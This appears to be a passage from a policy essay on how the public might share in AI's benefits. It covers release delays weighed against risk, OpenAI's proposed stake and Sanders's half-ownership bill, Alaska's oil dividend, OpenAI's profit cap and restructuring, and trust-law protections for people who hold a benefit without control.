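The most serious objection to an unconditional claim to AI's benefits is that it could force developers to release dangerous systems. A company that spent six months testing a model might face complaints from everyone who could have used it in the meantime. A company in a hurry could use the same claim as an excuse to release a model early.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh can reply that the claim is pro tanto, so a large enough danger outweighs it. But the claim still has some weight, so a delay must do enough good to justify the harm it causes. Suppose a medical model would save 1,000 lives a month, but releasing it untested carries a 0.1 percent risk of a disaster that would kill ten million people. Testing lowers the risk, quickly at first and then more slowly. For the last column, suppose also that hospitals can use the model under supervision during the delay, which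 adds no risk and saves 700 of the 1,000 lives each month.

| Delay | Remaining risk of disaster | Expected deaths with no access meanwhile | Expected deaths with supervised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 months | 0.05% | 8,000 | 5,900 |
| 6 months | 0.03% | 9,000 | 4,800 |
| 12 months | 0.02% | 14,000 | 5,600 |

If there is no access in the meantime, a three-month delay is the best of these options, and a year's delay is worse than immediate release. If the disaster would kill a hundred million people, a year's delay becomes the best option. Nobody knows such numbers with any precision for a real model, and counting expected deaths ignores that the people at risk never consented to the risk. But a claim of this kind can favour a long delay over immediate release.

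Supervised access also reduces the harm that delay causes. With it, the best delay in the table rises from three months to six, because fewer people die as a result of waiting. The safe tools and services that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest in place of dangerous findings also reduce this harm. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview did too, since people could benefit from using software that its partners had repaired without having access to the model.

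This reply works less well for a developer with no safe service to offer and no profits to share. If its only system is too dangerous for anyone to use, it seems right that the developer owes outsiders nothing for now except an effort to make the system safer. Outsiders still have a claim, and the developer should reconsider it when the danger falls, much as a government may end a compulsory licence when the emergency is over.

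A harder problem is that a company withholding a system for profit can say it is doing so for safety. The Chamberlens would have had a respectable safety case for keeping their forceps secret. Patterson, a historian at the University of Houston, notes that forceps in unskilled or overeager hands could do more harm than good. Phillips recounts in *Men-Midwives of the past* that even Hugh Chamberlen, who went to Paris in 1670 hoping to sell the secret, fatally ruptured the uterus of a patient of the leading French obstetrician while trying to deliver her baby.

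But danger of that sort was a reason to train people, which the family could have done at any time in those hundred years. It also did not justify offering the secret for sale, since a payment from Parliament would not have made the forceps safer. An AI developer's safety reason can be checked in similar ways. It is more believable if the developer would turn away a rich customer on the same grounds as a poor one, and if it is spending money on removing the danger. Outsiders need some information to make these checks. When OpenAI published its mathematical results, it said it was working to release the model responsibly, but it did not name a particular danger or give a date in the announcement.

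## Public shares in AI companies, with and without votes

In 2026 OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed giving the American public part-ownership of the country's AI companies. OpenAI offered a small stake and left open whether it would carry votes. Sanders wanted half of each large company's stock, with votes and board seats. A member of OpenAI's board could ask why the company was holding a model back, and would normally get a fuller answer than the public.

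### A gift of up to 5 percent

OpenAI first described its Public Wealth Fund in a policy paper on April 6, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every citizen, including those with no money in the stock market, a stake in the growth from AI. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the fund could buy "diversified, long-term assets" in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper, OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

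In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed donating between 1 and 5 percent of its stock to the US government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been talking to officials about a stake for more than a year. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage to a fund like the one that pays Alaska's oil dividend. No other developer had said it would take part.

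Nobody had decided who would hold the shares. The government or a new public fund could keep them. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) also mentions putting them into Trump accounts, a type of investment account for children. A child with such an account would own something she could eventually spend, whereas her share of a public fund might be worth only what the fund chose to pay her.

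The voting rights were also unsettled, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), but they would matter little. A holder of 5 percent could hardly win a vote against OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which owns 26 percent of the company and legally controls it.

The stake would not bring people much money either. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. Five percent of that is $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value annually, each person would get about $6 a year.

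In a Financial Times article that week, Altman wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". Under this approach, the public receives money through the fund and exercises control through regulation. The government was already influencing OpenAI's releases without owning any of the company. Six days before news of the talks, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval.

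### Half of the stock

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders writes that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He concludes that the public should have a share of the wealth and a direct role in deciding what the companies do.

He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It would put a one-time tax on any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, and the company would pay by issuing new stock to the government until it held 50 percent. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, which would halve each existing owner's stake. The tax would cover data centres, AI chips and advanced robots as well as large models. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them.

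The government would receive half of each class of share, so it would hold half the votes even where founders have shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder holds 10 special shares with ten votes each. If the company could pay the whole tax in ordinary shares, it would issue 110 of them, and the government would have 110 votes out of 310, or about 35 percent. Under the bill, the government would get 100 ordinary and 10 special shares, which carry 200 votes out of 400.

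A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would cast these votes. With exactly half of them, it could block any motion that needed a majority, but it could not pass one without another shareholder's support. Citizens would get no vote in the fund, but they would have a say through the president and the members of Congress who choose the commission.

Sanders had promised the public "equal representation on each company's board", but the bill does not guarantee it. The commission would use its votes to elect as many directors as its stock allowed under each company's rules.

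Even equal representation would not always give the public a veto over releases, since shareholders rarely vote on products and boards leave many decisions to managers. Suppose a board has four directors from the fund and four others. If a release needs the board's approval, the fund's directors can block it by voting together, because a tied motion fails. But if managers can release a model unless the board objects, the fund's directors can't block it alone, because their motion to forbid the release would also tie.

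Sanders and OpenAI agree less than the bill suggests. In its findings, the bill names OpenAI among the industry leaders who support a fund so that Americans have "a seat at the table", but the sentence it quotes from OpenAI is only about a stake in economic growth. A quotation from Anthropic supports the bill's claim better, because it describes a fund that would influence how the industry behaves as well as distribute its wealth.

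### A thousand dollars each

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,029 for each of 340 million people.

That is more than 160 times the $6 from OpenAI's stake. The higher rate accounts for a factor of ten, and the rest comes from including companies worth about $14 trillion in total, instead of only OpenAI, which is worth $852 billion. If all of those companies gave 5 percent, as Altman wanted the leading developers to do, each American would get about $103 a year.

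The $1,029 is much less certain to arrive. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, minus running costs, but Congress would still have to pass a law to spend it. Congress could also put all the money into health care, education or housing instead of sending people cheques.

The fund would need cash too. If it sold no shares, the money would have to come from dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total for it to collect $350 billion. A developer that spends everything it earns on chips and data centres pays no dividend, however valuable its shares are. The fund could sell stock instead, but selling a twentieth of its holdings in the first year would reduce its stake from 50 to 47.5 percent, too little to block motions alone.

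Votes could help secure the income. The commission could press a profitable company to pay a dividend, while a fund with non-voting stock would have to take whatever the company offered. Even non-voting stock has an advantage over a simple share of profits, because if a developer reinvests its profits wisely, the public's shares become more valuable.

Sanders's office says that if the companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would have paid nothing for its shares. But if the fund lost 60 percent of its value, the yearly payment would fall from $1,029 to about $412, which would be a loss for a family that used the money for rent.

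### What it would cost investors

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the plan "straight up confiscation of property", according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026). Sanders thinks the companies took the public's work first. His argument supports some payment to the public, but it doesn't show that half is the right amount, particularly for a chip company that trained no model. Investors also bought their shares under rules that did not include this tax.

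The bill would affect later investment too. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion after paying the tax, with the fund and the private owners holding $5 billion each. The company then raises $1 billion from a new investor, and the bill requires it to issue the fund as many shares as the investor gets. The company is now worth $11 billion, and the fund owns half, or $5.5 billion. The investor wants shares worth the $1 billion she paid, which leaves the earlier private owners with $4.5 billion, $500 million less than they had before the investment.

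The same rule applies to stock that a company gives its staff as pay. AI developers raise money often and pay many employees partly in stock, so this might discourage investment more than people would expect from a "one-time tax". Congress could exempt new money, but the public's stake would then gradually fall below half.

### The stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into stock at $20.47 a share. Intel said when it announced the deal that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters. The stake is therefore close to a share without control, but the government holds it and citizens receive no dividend from it.

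By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent, during a broad rise in chip stocks. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Rebecca Patterson and Sebastian Mallaby discuss what the public has gained. Mallaby doubts that the government will sell its Intel stake, and if it keeps the shares, taxpayers would own something valuable without collecting the money.

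Mallaby also describes a New York Times report that Lutnick had called other technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. The government had given up most of its influence over Intel's decisions, but its stake gave it a reason to help Intel find customers. Intel has cut about 15 percent of its workforce since the deal, although one aim of the law that funded the grants was to create jobs.

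The three arrangements differ as follows.

| | OpenAI's offer | Sanders's bill | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake | 1 to 5 percent | 50 percent of each class of stock | 9.9 percent |
| How the government gets it | Donation | Tax paid in new stock | Grants converted into stock |
| Who casts the votes | Undecided | A public commission | The government, mostly in line with Intel's board |
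| Yearly payment per American | About $6, if a 5 percent stake pays out 5 percent | About $1,029, if Congress spends it all on cheques | None |

The US government's stake in Intel is an imperfect precedent for stakes in AI developers. For Intel, the government could use money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, but Axios expects that a deal with the AI companies would need a new act of Congress. Even the Intel stake faces a lawsuit arguing that only Congress can authorise the government to own part of a publicly traded company.

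### Owning companies and regulating them

If the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether OpenAI could release a model. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) share the senator's aims but object to his plan mainly because of this conflict of interest. They expect that a government with a large stake would be tempted to weaken regulation, tolerate mistreatment of workers and users, and encourage people to use AI even where it was unsuitable.

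The government already has a financial interest in these companies' success because it taxes their profits. At the federal rate of 21 percent, it collects $21 of each extra $100 of profit. If it also owned 5 percent of the stock, as under OpenAI's offer, it would own $3.95 of the $79 left after tax. Its total interest would rise to about $25, which would change its incentives only slightly. If it owned half the stock, as under Sanders's bill, its interest would be $60.50, nearly triple what it is now.

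Stock prices also react faster than tax revenue. If regulators considered a rule that would lower the value of AI companies by 10 percent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion as soon as investors heard about it, and the yearly payment would fall by about $103 a person. The rule might still be worth having, but politicians would have to defend it to voters whose payments had shrunk.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier also argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy, although its government owns large stakes in them. But Norway also earns a great deal from taxing oil, so it is hard to tell how much the shares affected that policy.

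The senator's bill partly addresses this by making the commission responsible for promoting worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The fund's directors could pursue these goals even at the expense of the company's finances, and nobody could sue them for it. Such a fund would be less likely to chase profits than an ordinary pension fund. But the commission's duties would not bind Congress or the regulatory agencies, which write the rules for AI, and Congress would be spending the payout.

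Board seats could also make regulation better informed. A developer would find it harder to hide an unreleased model from its own directors than from the public. The bill would make the commission publish its votes every quarter and report on its work each year, though the reports could leave out confidential company information.

If the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it could gain by holding back Anthropic's models. Altman has proposed that all the leading developers give the same percentage, which would remove most of that incentive, but Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic was not in the talks.

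The companies may want the government to have a stake for this reason. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation and other dangers. Mallaby thinks Altman wants to show investors that the government supports OpenAI and will give it contracts. Sanders's bill would forbid using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still fund a rescue with other money.

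### Who would cast the public's votes

The commission might also use its votes to benefit whoever was in power. Under the bill, the president would choose the seven members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader for four seats and the Speaker of the House for the other three. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan, but the leaders would consult senior committee members from both parties on only five of the seats and would not need those members' agreement. In 2026 Republicans held both posts and the presidency, so President Trump would have appointed the first commission from lists drawn up by other Republicans.

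One party could hold up to four of the commission's seven seats, which is a majority. Members would need Senate confirmation and would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. They could not hold AI stocks while serving, or take a job with an AI company for five years afterwards. These rules would make it harder for a president to control the commission day to day, but a party that won several elections in a row could still fill it with people who shared its views.

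Non-voting stock would avoid the problem, but private owners could then make decisions that the government's votes could have blocked. Which risk is worse depends on how much one trusts the current government compared with the companies, and people tend to change their minds about this after an election.

American Action Forum, a policy institute, warns that the fund's directors, who would sit on the board of every large AI company and share the same goals, might lead supposed competitors to act together. American law already forbids one person from serving on the boards of two competing companies. The bill bans the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competitors behave, but the institute doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the directors have the same instructions.

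Someone who worries about safety might instead fear that courts would enforce the ban strictly. Several AI leaders have said that no company can slow down alone, and Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down. An owner of half of every developer would be well placed to slow them all down together. But if the commission made them all delay their next models by six months, it would be coordinating competitors. A regulator with clear authority to delay dangerous systems could apply the same rule to every developer, whether or not the public owned any shares.

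### A tax and a public model

Nathan Sanders and Schneier propose separate policies for raising public money from AI and for influencing how AI companies behave. The government would raise the money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use, or a tax on the tokens (pieces of text) that models process. Public institutions would influence companies by building and running their own AI models, which private companies would have to at least match to win customers. Sanders and Schneier call this an AI Public Option, by analogy with public health insurance that competes with private insurers.

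Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public servants and university researchers built with appropriately licensed data and a public supercomputer. They concede that it does not seriously compete with the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but think it is far better on transparency and compliance with European rules.

If a private developer raised its prices or withdrew a model, a clinic that relied on it could switch to a public model, provided the public one was good enough for the work. Citizens would also have a say over the public model through the institutions that ran it. But they would have no say over what OpenAI released, so a public model could not stop the release of a dangerous system. Nathan Sanders and Schneier accept that direct regulation is also necessary.

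Their taxes would also create some conflict of interest, because a government that taxed data centres' energy would collect more money when they used more of it. The conflict would probably be milder than under half-ownership, which would give the government an interest in every rise in the companies' value. The tax would also leave the companies' ownership unchanged, and a government could adjust the rate each year. It seems a better way than half-ownership to share the money without taking control, though voters might be less willing to abolish a fund held in their name.

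### People outside the United States

Sanders's bill says that AI is built on the knowledge of humanity and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but it limits the payments and services to people in the United States. If the argument about books, songs and code gives an American a claim, it should also give one to a novelist in Nigeria whose books were in the training data. OpenAI's fund has the same limit, since it would pay citizens.

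Some people abroad would even lose. A foreign pension fund with shares in an American chip company would have its stake halved, and its members would get no payment in return. They would also have no vote for the officials who chose the commission.

An American senator writes bills for American voters, and Congress would be more likely to pass a national dividend than a global one. The government also taxes and regulates these companies for its citizens. These points explain why a first fund might be national, but they don't answer the novelist.

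The $350 billion payout would come to about $43 each if it were divided among 8.2 billion people. The money would be worth far more to the very poor, since it could cover the $300 billion cost of a $3-a-day floor and leave $50 billion. If Congress sent only a tenth of the payout abroad, each American would still get $926, and the $35 billion would pay for about an eighth of that floor. Other countries could create their own funds, but few have a leading AI developer to tax.

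### Public support and prospects

Many Americans support a large public stake in AI companies. Verasight (2026), a survey firm, polled 1,690 American adults in the second half of June. Schena (2026) paraphrases the question as whether the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-run investment fund, and 69 percent were in favour. HRD's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* reports that support fell only to 64 percent when the question linked the policy to Sanders, and that 48 percent of Republicans still backed it.

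The poll is good evidence that a compulsory transfer does not shock most Americans, but weaker evidence that they want control. According to Schena, the question mentions stock and a fund, but not who should cast the votes or what people would accept in return for them. A person who wanted $1,000 a year and a person who wanted to stop a dangerous model could both have said yes. Some respondents might have changed their minds after hearing about the effect on investment.

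Sanders did not expect his bill to pass, and Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December 2026 and will lapse in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it. If it lapses, Sanders could introduce it again.

OpenAI and the government do not appear to have announced an agreement by December. The July reports described the talks as preliminary. Sanders had already told Altman in person that he saw a voluntary 5 percent stake as an attempt to buy off the public.

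## How secure a benefit is when its holders lack control

If the public had non-voting stock in an AI company, or a right to a tenth of its profits, other people would still run the company. A practical objection to any such arrangement is that whoever controls an asset can reduce what everyone else gets from it. Republican political theorists would add that this dependence is wrong in itself, but the practical objection should also worry people who care only about receiving the payments.

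### Five ways to shrink a share

The people who run a developer, or who write the rules it has to follow, could reduce the public's share in at least five ways.

- They can redefine the share base. A developer that owes part of its "AI profit" could build its model into office software and report the income as software sales.
- They can move profit to another company that they own.
- They can reinvest the money instead of paying it out.
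- They can dilute a stake by issuing new shares cheaply to themselves or their allies.
- They can repeal the rule. A legislature can amend a tax, and the parties to a contract can agree to rewrite it.

A developer can greatly reduce what it owes the public by moving profit to another company. Suppose a Californian developer makes $10 billion a year in profit and owes the public 10 percent of it, or $1 billion. It transfers the rights to its model to a subsidiary in Bermuda and pays the subsidiary $8 billion a year to use them. The Californian company's profit falls to $2 billion and the public's share to $200 million. The owners are no poorer, because they also own the subsidiary. A better rule would count the whole group's profit. But the owners could then have the developer pay the fee to a separate company that they owned personally, and somebody would have to prove that $8 billion was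 too much.

Reinvestment is harder to police because it is often a good decision. A developer that spends its profit on data centres may be avoiding a payment or making everyone's shares more valuable, and outsiders may not know which for years. Issuing new shares can be harmless too. Suppose a public fund owns 5 of the 100 shares in a company worth $100 billion, so its stake is worth $5 billion. If the company sold another 100 shares for $100 billion, the fund would own 2.5 percent of a company worth $200 billion, and its stake would still be worth $5 billion. If the company instead gave those 100 shares to its founders, the fund's stake would fall to $2.5 billion.

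### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil wealth since 1982. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25 percent of oil royalties and some other mineral revenue into the Permanent Fund, which invests it. The legislature cannot spend the fund's principal without another constitutional amendment, but it can spend the investment income.

State law sets the formula for the dividend. The state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21 percent of the total and divides half of that equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion in each of the five years, 21 percent of the $20 billion would be $4.2 billion. Half of that would be $2.1 billion, so 600,000 residents would get $3,500 each.

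For more than thirty years, Alaska paid the dividends its formula required. Then oil revenue fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the legislature's funding for dividends from an estimated $1.362 billion to $695.65 million. Each resident received $1,022, about half what people had expected. The rest stayed in the Permanent Fund's earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend on other things.

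State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to dedicate the fund's income to dividends, so that the money would move automatically each year and the governor would have nothing to veto. But Alaska's constitution generally forbids dedicating revenue in advance, because its framers wanted each year's legislature and governor to control spending. The state supreme court held that the amendment exempted money going into the fund from this rule, but not income coming out. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), Justice Daniel Winfree wrote that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs."

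The formula is still in the statute, but lawmakers now set the amount. The payments below come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* and, for the latest year, the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

| Year | Paid to each resident | What the formula would have paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | About $2,000 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | More than $2,300 |
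| 2024 | $1,702 | About $3,500 |
| 2026 | $1,200 | About $3,650 |

The last two payments include $298 and $200 of energy relief. The $1,000 residents got in 2025 was the lowest dividend ever after inflation, according to *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026).

The difference helps pay for state services such as schools and police. The fund covers between 50 and 60 percent of state operations, as Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports. The Alaska Office of Management and Budget's *Overview of the FY2027 Governor’s Budget* (2026) estimated that paying the full formula dividend would turn a $150 million surplus into a deficit of about $1.5 billion. But cutting the dividend is harsher on people with low incomes. The 2026 gap of $2,450 is about 12 percent of the income of a fisherman who earns $20,000, and 0.6 percent of the income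 of a surgeon who earns $400,000.

Alaska is also an imperfect example of people without control, because residents elect the legislators who set the dividend, and their votes may well have helped them. The Juneau Empire reports that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years. Payments averaged about $2,060 in 2022, 2024 and 2026, against about $1,140 in 2021, 2023 and 2025, although high oil prices explain part of the difference. If the United States paid an AI dividend to people abroad, they could not vote out members of Congress who cut it.

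The state could also end the dividend altogether. Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*, reports that Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed in June 2026 to end it with a single payment of $10,000. A resident would collect that much in dividends in a little over eight years at the 2026 rate, or in under three years if the state followed its own formula.

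### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI was a pure nonprofit until 2019, when it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. OpenAI (2019) announced that the subsidiary's investors and staff could earn only a limited return, and that anything above the limit would belong to the nonprofit. First-round investors could collect at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later caps to be lower.

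The arrangement came with safeguards. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and only directors with no financial stake in it could vote on payouts to investors. But OpenAI also said in the announcement that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

The cap may have started to loosen well before the company dropped it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 620 times after ten years.

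OpenAI then planned to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Under the first version of the plan, this company would run the business while the nonprofit held shares and did charitable work. In April 2025 a group of legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. Their open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), objected mainly that the nonprofit would give up control, which the signatories thought worth more to its mission than any amount of money, and that lifting the cap could mean "a massive reallocation of wealth from humanity at large" to shareholders.

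OpenAI restructured mainly because it needed capital. Altman said demand for AI tools had been much higher than expected and that the new company would be "a more understandable structure" (Fortune, 2025). Investors also had strong bargaining power. SoftBank made a $22.5 billion investment conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

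The final terms, which OpenAI announced on October 28, 2025, kept the nonprofit in control and removed the cap, so everyone's stock can now grow in value without limit. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can replace all of the company's directors. The foundation owns 26 percent of the stock, which was worth about $130 billion at the time, and holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

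Whether the public lost money depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff take a combined $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything.

| What OpenAI is eventually worth | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
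| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the warrant |

With these numbers, the new terms are better for the nonprofit until the company is worth about $1.35 trillion, and much worse if it is extraordinarily successful. (The real total of the caps could be higher or lower, and each new investor would have added to it.) Extraordinary success is also when AI is most likely to have replaced people's jobs, and so when they would most need the nonprofit's money.

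The nonprofit's own directors agreed to this on the public's behalf, voting unanimously after taking independent financial advice. Altman and all but one of the other directors were also to sit on the company's board, which makes it hard for them to prove that the deal was fair. The overlap doesn't show that they struck a bad bargain, since a company short of capital might have been worth less to everyone.

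The OpenAI Foundation, like Alaska's voters, is therefore not a holder without control. It had full legal control and still gave up its claim to the excess. Both cases are evidence against the assumption that control is enough to keep a benefit safe. They are much weaker evidence about how people fare without control, and they can't be used to estimate how often benefits shrink, because both became famous when a benefit shrank. Alaska's three decades of formula payments, for example, would have drawn little news coverage outside the state.

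### Accounts and lawsuits

Trust law protects people who benefit from assets they do not manage. Suppose a woman's grandfather leaves $1 million in trust for her. The trustee owns and invests the money, and she can't tell him which shares to buy. But she can demand accounts showing what he did with it. If he breaks the terms of the trust, she can sue, and a court can replace him or make him repay the loss with his own money.

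The public has no such position at the leading AI companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that typically only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce its duties. The people a public benefit corporation is supposed to help cannot sue it for neglecting them. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with the power to choose most of its directors, but this is a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Anthropic's lawyers say that the company and some groups of its stockholders can enforce the trust. Stockholders have little reason to sue trustees who let the company do something unsafe and profitable.

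An attorney general can still achieve a good deal. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that agreements with the two states left the nonprofit with a veto on new model releases. The officials did not preserve the cap, and no member of the public could have sued to keep it.

Some supporters of the Windfall Clause proposed a global trust with every living person as a beneficiary. This would give everyone the right to sue the trustees, but individuals would have little reason to use it. If the trustees wasted $1 billion, each of 8.2 billion beneficiaries would lose about 12 cents, far less than a lawsuit would cost. The trust would need an auditor or public official to monitor it, or lawyers who could sue for all the beneficiaries together.

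A trust protects only the money that reaches it. A beneficiary whose trust holds airline shares can sue the trustee for losing them, but she can't sue the airline for paying a low dividend. A trust for AI profits would therefore need its own rights against the developer, such as the right to audit the whole group's books and take disputes to court. An auditor would soon find an $8 billion licence fee going to Bermuda, but could do very little about $8 billion of honest spending on research, which would reduce profits by the same amount.

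Independent trustees help too, but OpenAI's history shows that their power can be limited. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not run the company without its staff. Trustees who only collect and distribute money would be in a stronger position, because they need nothing from the developer except payment.

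### Putting a share in a constitution

Alaska offers a rough test of constitutional protection within a single fund, because its constitution protects the principal and leaves the income to ordinary law. The fund was worth $86.3 billion in early 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026), while the dividend paid from that income had fallen to a third of the amount set by the formula. This is decent evidence that entrenchment works, but it is limited because lawmakers have so far had the income to spend and have never been desperate enough to want the principal.

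Supporters of the dividend have also tried to guarantee it in the state constitution. In early 2024 an amendment failed in the state House, where its 22 votes to 18 fell five short of the required two-thirds, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska House votes down constitutional guarantee for Permanent Fund dividend*. Opponents said the state couldn't afford it. The formula would have cost about $2.3 billion that year, around a third of general-purpose revenue, according to Stone (2024), in *Alaska House debates constitutional amendment guaranteeing Permanent Fund dividend payment*.

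Even if it had passed, the amendment would have guaranteed less than it seemed to, because it required the state to pay a dividend but left the formula to ordinary law, which the legislature could have changed. The governor proposed a new amendment in January 2026. His elected successor, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, also plans to amend the constitution's rules on the fund, and Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, argues that this change must include the dividend.

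A constitution could instead guarantee a percentage of the state's yearly draw from the fund. Dividends made up between 22 and 50 percent of the draw in fiscal years 2019 to 2025, according to Legislative Finance's *PFD Payment/Person, FY19-25* (2025). If the constitution fixed that share at 25 percent, lawmakers could not cut the dividend without also cutting the money they had to spend. Shareholders of the same class have a similar protection against each other. For AI, a guaranteed percentage would work better than a fixed sum because nobody knows what the profits will be. It would not prevent the controllers from moving profit out before the split.

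### Holding capital or receiving income

People can avoid depending on next year's payment by owning the asset that produces it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts proposals for redistributing wealth by how much control they give people over capital. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that could do nearly all human work.

| Proposal | Who holds the capital | What a citizen can do if payments shrink |
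|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Wealthy owners | Appeal to the owners |
| Universal basic income | Private owners, whom the state taxes | Vote for a different government |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Vote for a government that will use its shares differently |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Vote as a shareholder, if the shares carry votes |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Each citizen, with a device that can shut down some equipment | Switch the equipment off |

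Trammell and Ho admit that the last proposal might sound cartoonish, and that devices for destroying important infrastructure would be dangerous. They include it because a strike works in much the same way. Workers today can stop production by staying home, which gives governments and employers a reason to keep them content. If machines do the work, people who live on a basic income will have no labor to withhold.

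They also give the case against worrying. Rich countries already make large payments to people whose work has little market value, including disabled people and especially the elderly, and these payments need not stop. This is a fair point, but pensioners vote in large numbers. Their pensions show that people can keep a benefit after employers stop needing them, and give little evidence about whether they would keep it after losing political influence.

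Owning stock gives some protection against most of the five ways to shrink a share, including reinvestment. If a developer moves to another country, its shareholders still own it, whereas a government that relied on taxing it may get nothing. A legislature that wants a shareholder's money has to take it from her, which is more conspicuous than leaving a payment out of the budget. Stock protects least against insiders who move profit to a company of their own or give themselves cheap shares. Votes or a lawsuit by minority shareholders may help to stop them.

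How secure a benefit is depends heavily on who holds the stock. Alaska owns its fund, and residents receive only the income that the state decides to pay. Citizens would be in a similar position under Sanders's fund, despite its voting shares. If Alaska divided its fund among its 740,000 residents, each would have investments worth about $117,000, and no governor could halve the income with a veto. But the state would lose more than half of the money it runs on, so it would probably have to tax residents heavily. Ownership would change how the state took the money, and perhaps how much it took, but the state would still need it.

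People who own capital can also sell it, and a family behind on the rent might sell at a low price. Trammell and Ho point out that the state could give people cash and let those who want shares buy them. They give three reasons why it might provide capital directly: people may save too little, concentrated ownership may give a few owners too much power, and a state may be able to manage investments more cheaply than millions of individuals. The second reason is the most relevant here, because it means that each person who keeps her shares helps protect her neighbours as well as herself.

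Ownership would also give the farmer in Malawi a more secure benefit. Malawians cannot vote in American elections, so they could not punish Congress at the polls for dropping a foreign dividend from the budget. Taking away shares held in her own name would mean seizing a foreign investor's property, and other foreign investors, on whom American companies depend, would notice the seizure.
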